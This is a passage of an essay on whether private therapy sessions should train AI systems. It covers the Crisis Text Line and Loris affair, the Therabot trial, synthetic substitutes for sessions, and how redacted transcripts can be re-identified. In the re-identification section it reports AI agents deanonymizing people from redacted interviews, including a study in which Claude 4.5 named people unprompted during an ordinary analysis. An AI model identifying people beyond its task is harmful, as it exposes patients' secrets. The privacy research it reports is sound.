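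Carter and colleagues conclude that a social licence requires reciprocity, non-exploitation and service of the public good. Not everyone has to agree, but reasonable citizens must be able to recognize both the decision and the way officials reach it as defensible. Public anger alone does not show that a use is wrong, because people may object to a program they have misunderstood. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a review in which attitudes to sharing records improved once researchers had explained the benefits.

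Makers of documentation tools would have trouble meeting these conditions. The English leaflet was poor, but it was meant for patients, whereas SimplePractice tells therapists about retention and leaves it to them to tell patients. Therapy patients also have at least as much reason as a GP's patients to expect that what they say will stay confidential.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

The nearest precedent for turning sessions into a commercial product is Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit whose volunteers have counseled people in crisis by text message since 2013. It used the messages to train its counselors and to decide whom to answer first, and it gave vetted academic researchers access to conversations with identifying details removed. In 2016 it promised those researchers that it would "never ever ever" share data for commercial use.

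Reierson (2024), a former volunteer whose own words are in the data, writes in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that the promise had disappeared from Crisis Text Line's website by July 29, 2017. Public records show that Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was formed that November and on January 10, 2018, received a license to use de-identified conversations. Nancy Lublin was chief executive of both organizations for at least a year and a half. Crisis Text Line wrote in a post quoted by Truth or Fiction that it was Loris's majority shareholder, and Silicon Republic reported that Loris had pledged it a share of revenue.

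The technology researcher danah boyd (2022) gave the fullest defense, and retracted it, in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*. As a board member, she had voted for the arrangement. The board had turned down offers to buy the data and refused Loris full access to its systems. It allowed Loris controlled access to scrubbed conversations, on terms modeled on those for researchers, to build tools for training people outside the helpline. Some members hoped the stake would eventually help pay for crisis counseling. She supported the arrangement because she thought that if more people learned to handle a crisis, fewer would need a helpline. She described this as paying forward what the helpline had learned from its texters.

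Loris, by contrast, sold software that helps customer service agents judge a customer's mood and compose a reply. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris advertised that intelligence drawn from nearly 200 million messages was at the core of its AI.

Politico exposed the arrangement on January 28, 2022. Crisis Text Line answered that the data were anonymous and that every texter received a link to its terms at the start and consented to them. EPIC (2022), a privacy group that had once praised the helpline's handling of data, replied that commercial use of such conversations was wrong no matter how well they were anonymized. In boyd's view, accepting the terms of service did not amount to consent, since she had always assumed that nobody in crisis would read them.

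On January 31, Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, it announced that it had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. The helpline's current chief executive, Trujillo (2025), writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the helpline required Loris to return or delete the data and never made money from the relationship. Neither statement mentions the software that Loris had already developed with the data.

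The maker of a companion system could argue that its product is closer to care than customer service software is, and boyd's idea of paying it forward would suit such a product better than it suited Loris. But in the Loris affair, the texters were in crisis, the helpline had broken a promise, the product had nothing to do with mental health, and a company stood to profit. The public outcry doesn't show which of these mattered most. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, suggests that the main mistake was assuming that people who accept research by a noncommercial body will also accept commercial use.

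### Oversight in place of individual consent

If patients aren't asked for consent, someone else has to protect their interests. A data access committee can examine each request and refuse those with too little public value. Crisis Text Line had such a committee, made up of outside academics and technology experts, and also required approval from the researchers' own ethics boards. Eysenbach calls this approach exemplary, but the helpline apparently never consulted the committee about Loris. Such oversight protects patients only if it is required for every use of the data, including uses by the organization that holds the data and by companies it owns.

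Porsdam Mann and colleagues would leave decisions on riskier projects to a national research authority that answers to elected officials and is audited by a separate body. The authority would also compensate anyone harmed by a leak, without requiring them to prove fault.

Researchers could work in a safe haven, a secure facility from which they cannot remove the data. Alternatively, the records can stay with the organizations that hold them. In Sentinel, a US government system for monitoring medical products, a central office sends an analysis program to each organization, which runs it and returns summary counts, with de-identified data where possible. A therapy platform could run a study of therapist behavior in the same way, without any transcript having to leave its servers. This protection is less complete for a companion system. Its developers could train the model inside the secure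 facility, but to sell it they would have to take it out, along with anything it had memorized.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, will apply similar safeguards across the European Union. Under its original timetable, the rules on secondary use take effect in March 2029 for most health data and in March 2031 for some kinds, including genetic data. Public bodies will issue permits, and permit holders will analyze the data in secure environments from which they may download only non-personal results. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but opting out does not affect permits already issued, and member states may make exceptions for certain public purposes.

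Therapists who practice alone will generally not have to supply data, though a large therapy platform might. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or to set insurance terms, but it allows companies to develop products and train algorithms if the work is meant to benefit patients or others who use or provide care. The maker of a companion system could therefore apply for a permit, even though Ballantyne and Schaefer's rule against commercialization would not allow this use.

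## The view that private sessions should be left out

Some therapists think private sessions should stay out of AI development altogether, even if a company removes the names and the patient agrees. They would rather have no transcripts at all than rely on committees, permits and secure facilities to control how people use them.

Few organizations have said outright that private sessions should be left out of AI training. In its brief on SimplePractice, which ClearHealthCosts quotes at length, the Psychotherapy Action Network asks therapists to decide for themselves at what point the risks to patients would outweigh the benefit of easier notes, and whether they are comfortable with their sessions improving commercial products.

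### What patients could lose

Patients tell a therapist things they tell nobody else, partly because they believe their words will stay private. Quill Therapy Solutions' *Therapy Session Privacy*, a vendor's page that states the argument clearly, points out that therapists used to record sessions for particular purposes, such as training and supervision, and that ethics codes had separate rules for recording. A documentation tool makes recording routine. On this view, recording can do harm even without a leak, because a patient who knows that software is transcribing every word may talk as if a third person were present.

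A company that stores transcripts to improve notes may also find other uses for them later, or a court may ask for them. Frederic Reamer, an emeritus professor of social work who testifies in malpractice cases, told ClearHealthCosts that lawyers typically ask for the entire clinical record, which now includes electronically stored information. He said a judge could order an AI platform to re-identify someone's exchanges with it. That would be hard with SimplePractice's pool if de-coupling works as the company describes. Still, a company that never has the transcript avoids the risk that someone will demand it, steal it or find a new use for it.

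People who want private sessions left out of training data don't think consent solves the problem, because one patient's agreement affects others. Once most patients accept recording, anyone who refuses has to explain why, and new patients may never learn that therapy can be done without it.

Taken strictly, this view would also rule out the taped sessions that therapists have long learned from. Those tapes have a few known listeners and a limited purpose, unlike a company's pool of sessions. That difference is a good reason to keep ordinary sessions out of commercial pools, but a much weaker reason to stop a patient from giving her sessions to a particular study that she understands.

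### What therapists could lose

A transcript also contains the therapist's work, and some therapists fear they are training their replacements. About 2,400 mental health professionals at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California held a one-day strike on March 18, 2026. In *2400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday March 18* (2026), their union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, accused Kaiser of deploying technology to replace them. According to ClearHealthCosts, the strike was over software that screens patients and determines how quickly they need to be seen. The union also said Kaiser would not repeat its Southern California contract's promise that the intention of new technology "is not to replace" clinicians. The broadcaster KQED reported that the union also accused Kaiser of wanting to make layoffs easier.

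Kaiser called the union's claim false and has also denied using recordings to train AI models. AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* reported that Kaiser does not currently use AI for therapy. The strike is good evidence of what therapists fear, but it doesn't show that anyone at Kaiser is building an automated therapist from their sessions.

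Therapists complain that a company training a model on their questions and timing acquires a skill that took them years to learn. Patient consent and the removal of names do not address this complaint. Paying therapists or giving them a right to refuse could settle it without protecting patients. Therapists also have an interest in limiting competition that people on a waiting list may not share.

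Good substitutes for session data would strengthen the privacy arguments for leaving sessions out but weaken the arguments about therapists' jobs. If a company can build a good model from other material, patients' sessions can stay private with little loss to the people who would use the model. But withholding sessions would then do nothing for therapists' jobs. Contract terms would protect those jobs more directly, as would laws like those in Illinois and Nevada that prohibit AI from providing therapy.

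### How Dartmouth built Therabot

Talkspace and Slingshot chose to use clinical data for Tee and Ash, but that does not show that they needed it. The best evidence that a developer can do without private sessions is Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth began building in 2019. According to Valley News (2026), it was the first mental health chatbot built on generative AI to produce clinical results in a published trial.

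In Pushkin's podcast episode *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist on the team, described three attempts. The team first trained a model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer forums about mental health. They had reason to try this, since research suggests that such peer networks help people. But when Jacobson typed that he felt depressed and asked what to do, the model reproduced the despair in the forum posts, answering that it had trouble getting out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

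The researchers next trained a model on thousands of psychotherapy training videos, in which a professional treats either a consenting patient or an actor. This model answered the same message with "mm hmm", and it often traced the user's problems to their parents within about five turns. Clinicians would have been happy with only about one reply in ten. The researchers call these early models "dramatic failures", according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025).

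Jacobson attributed the second failure to the format. A murmur encourages a patient who can see the therapist nodding but is useless in a chat window. Most documentation tools record spoken sessions, so their transcripts would have the same defect if used unedited as training material. Talkspace's messages wouldn't, because its patients and therapists were already typing. A more capable model might also learn more from speech than the small one the team had then.

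The team then wrote its own data. Postdocs, graduate students and undergraduates went through manuals for treatments that had done well in randomized trials, chapter by chapter, and chose techniques that suit a chat. They invented a patient with a problem and a personality, and wrote both sides of the conversation. A second team member reviewed every dialogue. In all, about 100 people spent more than 100,000 hours on the project.

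By mid-2022, a small model trained on these dialogues was giving replies that the team considered exactly right about 90% of the time, up from one in ten. However, the judges were members of the team that had written the dialogues. Over the next two years, the team looked for dangerous replies and wrote new training data to correct them. For example, early versions would give a user weight-loss help that didn't account for a possible eating disorder.

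Accounts of Therabot's training data differ in their wording. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review article, describes the data as "expert-curated transcripts" from sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). A reader could take that to mean real sessions. Jacobson's account is first-hand and much more detailed, and it fits Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), which refers to an original training set developed from best practices.

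### The 2025 trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, reports on 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through online ads and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. For four weeks, the Therabot group got a daily prompt to use the chatbot, and they could continue using it for another four.

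According to Dartmouth, Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and their concerns related to eating disorders fell by 19%. People on waiting lists often improve somewhat too, so the chatbot's own effect was probably smaller. Users spent about six hours with it on average. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson compared the results to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy, although nobody in the trial was assigned to a human therapist.

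Therabot worked under human supervision. For the first half of the trial, Jacobson read nearly every message, usually within about an hour. Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 of the chatbot's replies.

The trial shows that a chatbot fine-tuned on invented dialogues can help people, which is enough to refute a claim that private sessions are necessary. A chatbot trained on real sessions might have helped the participants more. The trial did not test this, because everyone in the treatment group used the same chatbot and the control group used none.

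### Other substitutes

Few developers can spend 100,000 hours writing dialogues. Role-play is quicker, and the person playing the client can at least surprise the therapist. In KokoroChat, a Japanese collection of 6,589 hour-long text sessions, trained counselors play both parts. Qi and Inaba (2026) use KokoroChat as a model of good counseling in *CounselTraj*, but accept that such sessions may not capture everything actual clients do. A counselor playing a client knows what the other counselor is trying to achieve, and has no marriage or job at stake.

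Bedi and Bucur (2026), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, compared language models, with and without access to CBT guidelines, against role-played sessions by licensed therapists. They found that the models could produce dialogue resembling CBT but were limited in empathy and consistency. Published guidance may therefore not be enough, but the study doesn't show whether training on private sessions would overcome these limitations.

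Published demonstrations are easy to obtain, but there are few of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, found 76 suitable CBT videos on sites such as YouTube and Vimeo. They judged the sessions authentic from labels, view counts and channel information, so some of the clients may have been acting. Patients who are willing to appear in such videos are also unusual.

Research collections with specific consent come closest to private sessions. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 recorded sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients repeatedly describe the traumatic event. The patients had consented and an ethics board had approved the protocols. But the researchers cannot release the sessions, so other teams can't train on them or check the results.

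Language models can write synthetic dialogues cheaply and in large numbers, but the dialogues are only as private as the material they are based on. When BN and colleagues compared their real sessions with 200 synthetic ones, the speakers took turns in much the same way, but the average synthetic turn was 23 words long, compared with 69 in the real sessions. The synthetic therapists often failed to monitor distress, which a therapist should do about every five minutes during exposure. One interrupted the treatment by praising a patient's "powerful insight" while the patient was reliving the trauma.

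Wang and colleagues scored the emotional content of the words in their videos and in synthetic sessions about similar problems. Emotional intensity varied much more in the real sessions. The difference was clearest for whole conversations and for counselors. It was small and inconsistent for clients, which counts against the view that synthetic patients are the main weakness.

Qi and Inaba did find weaknesses in the synthetic collections they examined. Clients tended to explain everything at the start, gave few short answers, and were too ready to report feeling better or ask for advice. The sessions were also short, averaging between 6 and 18 exchanges, compared with about 36 in the role-played and videotaped ones. In another collection, drawn from real online counseling, a language model had rewritten the clients' messages for privacy, and these clients resembled the synthetic ones. Rewriting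 sessions to protect patients may therefore remove the qualities that make real sessions worth having.

Developers can fix some of these faults without private sessions. Qi and Inaba labeled what each speaker was doing, such as asking an open question, hesitating or resisting, in about 1,000 highly rated role-plays. They trained a model to plan sessions with similar patterns and had another model expand short synthetic dialogues to follow the plans. The resulting 10,964 sessions are nearly as long as the role-plays.

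A counseling model trained on those sessions averaged 4.70 out of 5 over whole conversations, while the best of the nine other models averaged 3.82. But AI systems played the clients and scored the conversations, and the top-scoring model was built on a newer base model than at least some of the others. Psychology students also compared 50 of the expanded dialogues with dialogues from professional books. They preferred the book version in 46% of judgments and the synthetic version in 28%, and called the rest ties.

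### Training on real and substitute sessions

A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on real sessions and another on substitutes. Several research teams have come close to this with Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) compares versions trained on new synthetic conversations with one trained on Psych8k, its baseline from real-world data. *MAGneT* (2025) compares Psych8k with two synthetic collections.

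Psych8k is a poor stand-in for private sessions because GPT-4 rewrote the original conversations. *MAGneT* counts it as a synthetic dataset. If a model trained on invented sessions outperforms one trained on Psych8k, it has outperformed a model trained on GPT-4's rewrites. The rewriting may have reduced Psych8k's realism as much as it did for the online counseling that Qi and Inaba examined. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) compares only synthetic datasets, so it can rank them but cannot show what real sessions would add.

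### What scripts leave out

Defenders of using real sessions argue that scripts omit the hardest parts of therapy: silences, relapses, and ruptures, in which patient and therapist fall out or lose trust in each other. A dialogue written from a manual shows what should happen next, but a model also needs to respond well when a patient stops cooperating or starts drinking again after three good months.

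This is plausible for ruptures. Synthetic clients are too agreeable, and an author who writes both sides can always make the patient forgive the therapist. Role-players can be told to resist, but they may forgive more easily than someone who actually feels let down. Real transcripts would help only if developers could tell good repairs from bad ones, since a model will imitate a therapist's mistakes as readily as her successes.

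The need to teach a model about relapse is a better reason to use long records than single sessions. A platform's two-year record of a patient's messages can show what happened months earlier, but an hour of role-play cannot. The need to teach it about silence hardly justifies using transcripts at all. Documentation tools that delete the audio leave mostly words, and BN and colleagues removed pauses and laughter even from their research transcripts.

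Real users in Therabot's trial exposed a gap that years of careful scriptwriting had left. Some described symptoms of sexually transmitted disease and asked how to treat them. Therabot gave fairly reasonable medical advice when it should have sent them to a doctor, and Jacobson told Pushkin that nobody on the team had foreseen this. But these users were volunteers who knew that researchers would read their messages, so the team didn't need anyone's private therapy sessions to find the gap.

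### A comparison that would settle the matter

To find out whether private sessions make a better model, researchers could fine-tune four copies of one base model on equal amounts of text, using consented real sessions for one copy, expert-written dialogues for another, role-plays for the third and synthetic conversations for the fourth. They should convert all the text to the same chat format to avoid repeating Therabot's "mm hmm" problem. A fifth copy should get only written instructions, because a capable general model might do as well without special training. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a pilot trial with part of this design, comparing a therapy chatbot with an untrained one based on ChatGPT-4o and with a group that only completes assessments.

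Researchers would then randomly assign each patient one of the five chatbots, without telling them which. They would follow patients' symptoms for long enough to see relapses, count harmful replies and have clinicians rate the conversations blind. The trial would have to be large because the differences between five working chatbots are likely to be small. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the spread of individual outcomes. If d is 0.2, a small difference, that is 400 people per group, or 2,000 in all, nearly ten times as many as in Therabot's trial.

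Before starting, the researchers should also decide how much real sessions would have to improve results to matter. If the improvement were slight, developers would have little reason to ask patients for their sessions. A large improvement would be a reason to build bigger collections from patients who had specifically agreed, and people who want private sessions left out would then have to explain why those patients should not be free to contribute.

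## Whether removing identifiers protects the people in a transcript

Headway's invented therapy session about a client's breakup with Mike shows how much redaction leaves in place. The redacted version uses placeholders for Mike's name, the speakers' names, the client's age and birthday, and her mother's home town. It removes the client's office, her street and her mother's name without placeholders. This goes further than HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, which lets a company keep an age under 90 and probably the name of a former partner.

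The client's story is still readable after the identifiers are removed. Besides the breakup, the bad sleep and the mother's visit, the text shows that the client finds work overwhelming, worries about being alone once her mother leaves next week, and doesn't feel like celebrating her coming birthday. Even without dates, a reader can tell the order of events and roughly how far apart they were.

Nearly all the research on re-identification is about strangers. To identify a client from a transcript with her name removed, a stranger would have to link it to another source, such as a public record or a social media profile, that gave the same details along with her name. A few lines about a breakup offer very little to search for. But a colleague who knew that the client's mother had come to stay after the breakup might recognize her at once, without any other source.

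A real session also contains far more than Headway's example. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) uses language models to check how closely therapists follow a treatment, and its recorded sessions average about 180 turns. A year of therapy may produce dozens of such transcripts for one patient.

### How strangers have matched records to people

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and sex together are enough to single out 87% of the US population. Each is a quasi-identifier, a detail that identifies nobody by itself but can help identify someone when combined with others. Sweeney also found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a dataset without names by comparing it with public records. According to *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), her findings directly influenced Safe Harbor.

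Details other than names and addresses can also identify people. Washington State's hospital discharge data had no names or addresses, but included the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician. In 2013 Sweeney used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records, as Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*.

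In August 2016 the Australian health department published 30 years of medical bills for a tenth of the population, about 2.9 million people. It had encrypted the ID numbers and shifted every date by up to two weeks. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) showed that ordinary facts were still enough to single people out. More than 55,000 women in the data had a unique combination of birth year and dates of childbirth. Shifting the dates by up to 90 days would have spoiled the data for many studies of pregnancy, and more than 9,000 women would still have been unique.

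The team then ran 43 searches using facts about well-known Australians from news stories and Wikipedia pages, and seven returned a single matching record. A 10% sample should have included only about four of the 43 people, so some of the matches may be coincidences. Australia's privacy regulator nevertheless found that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable". The team, which had already identified several patients with confidence, disputed this in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019).

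Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. A patient in weekly therapy probably mentions more than 15 facts about herself within a month or two. But even if those facts together describe only her, an attacker must also find them in a source that names her, and much of what people tell a therapist appears in no such source.

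### Predicting who a hospital note is about

Jiang and colleagues tested whether this kind of matching works on text after software has removed the identifiers. They collected 222,949 clinical notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and redacted them with Philter, a common de-identification tool.

In their attack, a language model first reads a redacted note and predicts the patient's sex and borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient lives in a richer or poorer area, and whether they have public or private insurance. The attacker then looks up everyone in a patient database who fits the predictions and picks one of them at random.

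The model was BERT, which dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. It identified the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time and beat chance on all six attributes, even when trained on only 1,000 examples. For the borough, Jiang and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the percentage of the time the model ranks a patient who lives in a given borough above one who doesn't, so guessing scores 50.

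| What the model could read | AUC for predicting borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50.00 |
| The diagnosis alone | 58.57 |
| The de-identified note | 78.35 |
| The note with its identifiers | 82.78 |

Redaction lowered the model's score by only about four points. The drop may be small partly because hospital notes seldom include where a patient lives, since a model that could read an address ought to score higher than 82.78. Still, the score rises most when the model is given the de-identified note rather than the diagnosis, which gives it access to the ordinary details of a patient's life. One of the researchers' invented examples describes a patient who is pregnant and loves dressage, so a reader can guess that she is a woman in a well-off neighborhood. Therapy transcripts consist largely of such details, so they probably reveal more than hospital notes do.

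Knowing someone's borough is a long way from knowing her name. Jiang and colleagues calculate the chance of identifying a patient as

P(identified) = P(right group) × 1 / (number of people in the group)

The group of people who match the attacker's predictions includes the patient only if every prediction about her is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that all six predictions are correct for 20% of patients and that 80 people in the database match them. If the attacker picks one of those 80 at random, the chance of picking the right person is 0.20 × 1/80, or 0.25%. The attacker could instead accept either of the two most likely boroughs. If that raised the chance of including her to 30% but enlarged the group to 150 people, the chance of picking her would be 0.30 × 1/150, or 0.2%, which is slightly lower.

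The researchers tried all such combinations, and the best re-identified 0.34% of patients. An attacker who ignored the notes and always guessed the most common values would identify at most 0.0091%, about 37 times less. Among 100,000 patients, that is about 340 correct identifications instead of nine. But the attacker would also name the wrong person about 99,660 times and would have little way of telling which 340 were right.

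This figure could understate the risk for one reason and overstate it for another. The six attributes have only 5,760 possible combinations, so among 170,283 patients even perfect predictions would leave groups of about 30 people on average. An attacker who also used a patient's job or hobbies could narrow the group much further, which is why Jiang and colleagues call their estimate conservative. But they also assume that the attacker has a database of the entire patient population and notes with known answers to train on, and an outsider would rarely have either.

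With therapy transcripts, that assumption fits some people better than others. A company that sells practice software already has its therapists' client lists, and anyone who stole those lists would have them too. SimplePractice's de-coupling leaves the client list in place.

### AI agents that search the web

A language model with web search can identify people from redacted transcripts without a patient database. On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI system had conducted with people about their use of AI at work, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. The scientists mentioned published work in 24 of them, and models with web search linked six of those to a specific publication. Some of the publications were theses, which identified the scientist because a thesis has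 a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

Li told Anthropic the next day and suggested taking the interviews down. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", and clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page. Li pointed out that the script for another group of participants had assured them that their answers would not be "personally attributed" to them. A documentation company could not give Anthropic's answer, because patients have not agreed to publication and the company relies on redaction to protect them.

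Scientists are an imperfect guide to the risk for therapy patients because they are unusually easy to identify. The interviewer asked each of them to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, and their papers describe the same projects under their names. Most of what patients talk about, such as the details of a marriage, doesn't appear in any public source. But a patient may also discuss a lawsuit, an arrest, a car accident or a parent's death, which can leave a public record. In Washington State, news reports were enough to identify people in hospital data.

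Later studies have used stronger models and other kinds of text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 33 of the same scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not confirm them. They also identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, after removing the users' links to their own LinkedIn pages. They accept that people who had never tried to hide their identity are easier to find than most.

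Search histories resemble therapy transcripts more closely, because people search for help with illness, debt, legal trouble and family crises. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 40 histories from the search logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006, and it identified 10 of the people. They had chosen histories in which people repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so the result can't be generalized to all users.

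Ko and colleagues also found that agents may identify people without being asked. In a controlled test, they gave agents an anonymized source and a second source with overlapping details, and asked only for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 still named the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An employee who used an agent to study a pool of transcripts could learn who a patient was without trying to.

Wen and Li (2026) report the broadest results, in *AGENTDOXX*. They tested their attack on all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, most of them with people who are not scientists, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. This is ten times the rate in the hospital study, and the attack needed no list of candidates. But the interviews were about work, which leaves more traces online than private life does, and none of the participants confirmed the matches.

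To test identification against known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about Reddit users who had introduced themselves under their own names. The best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Everyone in the test had a public profile, so the researchers warn against reading this as an estimate for the population. The models' confidence ratings matter more for patients, because they helped separate right names from wrong ones. Names that the six strongest model setups gave with high confidence were correct 89% to 97% of the time. An attacker could use these ratings to discard most of the wrong names, which the attacker in the hospital study could not do. Wrong names also cause harm, because they attach one person's secrets to someone else.

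Models are quickly getting better at identifying people from transcripts. On 143 of the interviews, each of which at least one model had identified, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 named 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 named up to 95%. A company that keeps transcripts for years has to protect them against future models, and SimplePractice could not withdraw a patient's transcript from its pool if the risk grew.

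No published study appears to have tried to re-identify patients from real therapy transcripts. These transcripts combine the private subject matter of the hospital notes, which clinicians wrote about real patients, with the conversational detail of the interviews, in which people discussed their jobs in their own words. It's hard to say how far the lack of public traces to match against a transcript would offset the risk from all that detail.

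### Identifiers that the software misses

Redaction software can remove only the identifiers it finds. Palacios and colleagues tested several systems on 100 notes from a children's cancer service, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Two purpose-built tools caught 76% and 80% of them, although one of those tools normally uses a list of each patient's details, which the researchers withheld. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model with the best overall balance, caught 96%.

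The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these, and all were identifiers, such as local abbreviations for hospitals and the names of buildings. The researchers then corrected the annotations on the ten notes with the largest discrepancies. On those notes, Sonnet's success rate with basic instructions fell from 97% to 85%. These were the worst cases, but the result suggests that published accuracy figures may be too high because human annotators miss some identifiers. Therapy transcripts have their own local names, such as a family's nickname for a child or the regulars' name for a bar.

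Small error rates add up over a long session. Suppose a transcript contains 30 identifiers and software has a 98% chance of catching each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the software will miss at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, point out that a single missed identifier, such as part of a name or a date of birth, is usually not unique enough to identify a patient. They also describe two ways to reduce the risk further. Software can replace real names with invented ones, so that a reader cannot tell which names are real if it misses any. It can also search the text for the patient's name, taken from her record. A psychiatric hospital trust in London that uses this kind of search reports catching 98% of identifiers. A documentation company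 knows its clients' names and could do the same.

Software also removes words it should keep, and losing the name of a drug or a diagnosis can make a record misleading. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) ran several tools on 204 letters referring patients to arthritis specialists. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, caught 76% of the identifying words, but five out of six words it removed were not on the researchers' list of identifiers. Some of those were probably the names of doctors and clinics, which the researchers had chosen to leave in. Llama 3.3, a language model, caught 99%, and a quarter of the words it removed were not on the list. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* used Presidio to de-identify its real sessions.

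### People who already know the patient

The patient in the earlier example who was hiding her drinking from her husband has more to fear from him than from a stranger with a search agent. He would recognize their arguments, their children and the weekend she says she spent at her sister's. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers covers such a detail only if it is unusual enough to count as a unique characteristic.

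*Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) comes closest to measuring this risk. A language model rewrote 90 psychiatric cases from a published teaching collection, with instructions to change the names, places, relationships and distinctive events while keeping the diagnosis. Five psychiatrists then read ten of the originals and rated how identifiable the patient remained in the new version, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly connect the text to a particular person. The rewritten cases averaged 2.8, with a median of 3, so the rewriting often left the story recognizable.

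Lim and Kim's own method did much better. It turns a case into a diagram of symptoms, treatments and events that shows when each occurred and how they relate. It then changes the patient's age and circumstances as far as the diagnosis allows, and writes a new narrative from the altered diagram. The new narratives averaged 1.54, and none scored above 3. Two psychiatrists gave one of them a 3 because the patient had Lyme disease, which is rare enough in psychiatry that colleagues might remember the case by it.

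The psychiatrists compared two texts and did not know the patients. A husband knows far more about his wife than a psychiatrist learns from a page of case history, so the scores may understate the risk that close relatives would recognize a patient. The cases were also polished summaries written for teaching. Nobody has shown that the method works on an hour of conversation, in which a patient may describe the same event several times in different words.

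### Rewriting a transcript and what it costs

Rewriting a transcript also helps protect the speaker from being identified by strangers. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested several anonymization methods on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already traced to one person or a small group. Three models then tried to identify the speakers again. To measure what each method preserved, the researchers paired facts about each speaker with things the speaker had reported and counted how many pairs could still be recovered from the text.

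| Method | Speakers still identified, out of 53 | Usable detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Older method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| The researchers' method, AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word changes, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

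AURA looks for details that would help a search agent identify a speaker, including ones on no standard list, and replaces only those passages with vaguer wording. Its best versions left at most seven speakers identifiable and lost about a quarter of the usable detail. Randomly changing words provides a mathematical privacy guarantee that AURA lacks, but the strictest setting made the text worthless. The loosest setting kept 59% of the detail and left four to ten speakers identifiable, depending on which of the three models was used.

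Removing names kept almost everything in the interviews but protected people least, and it is the approach closest to what Headway and SimplePractice describe. Both companies also remove some details that a tool like Presidio would miss, so their transcripts may be safer than these figures suggest. The figures also come only from 53 interviews whose speakers an agent had already identified. Most of the 1,250 speakers were never identified, with or without rewriting.

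How much the lost detail matters depends on how the transcripts will be used. Staff who check AI notes for made-up details need the patient's actual words, because a transcript with altered facts would produce false alarms unless someone altered the note to match. A researcher counting how often therapists ask open questions could use a rewritten transcript. A company training a companion system doesn't need to know which town the mother lives in, but rewritten transcripts might lack the realism that Qi and Inaba found missing from rewritten messages.

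### Who can read the transcripts

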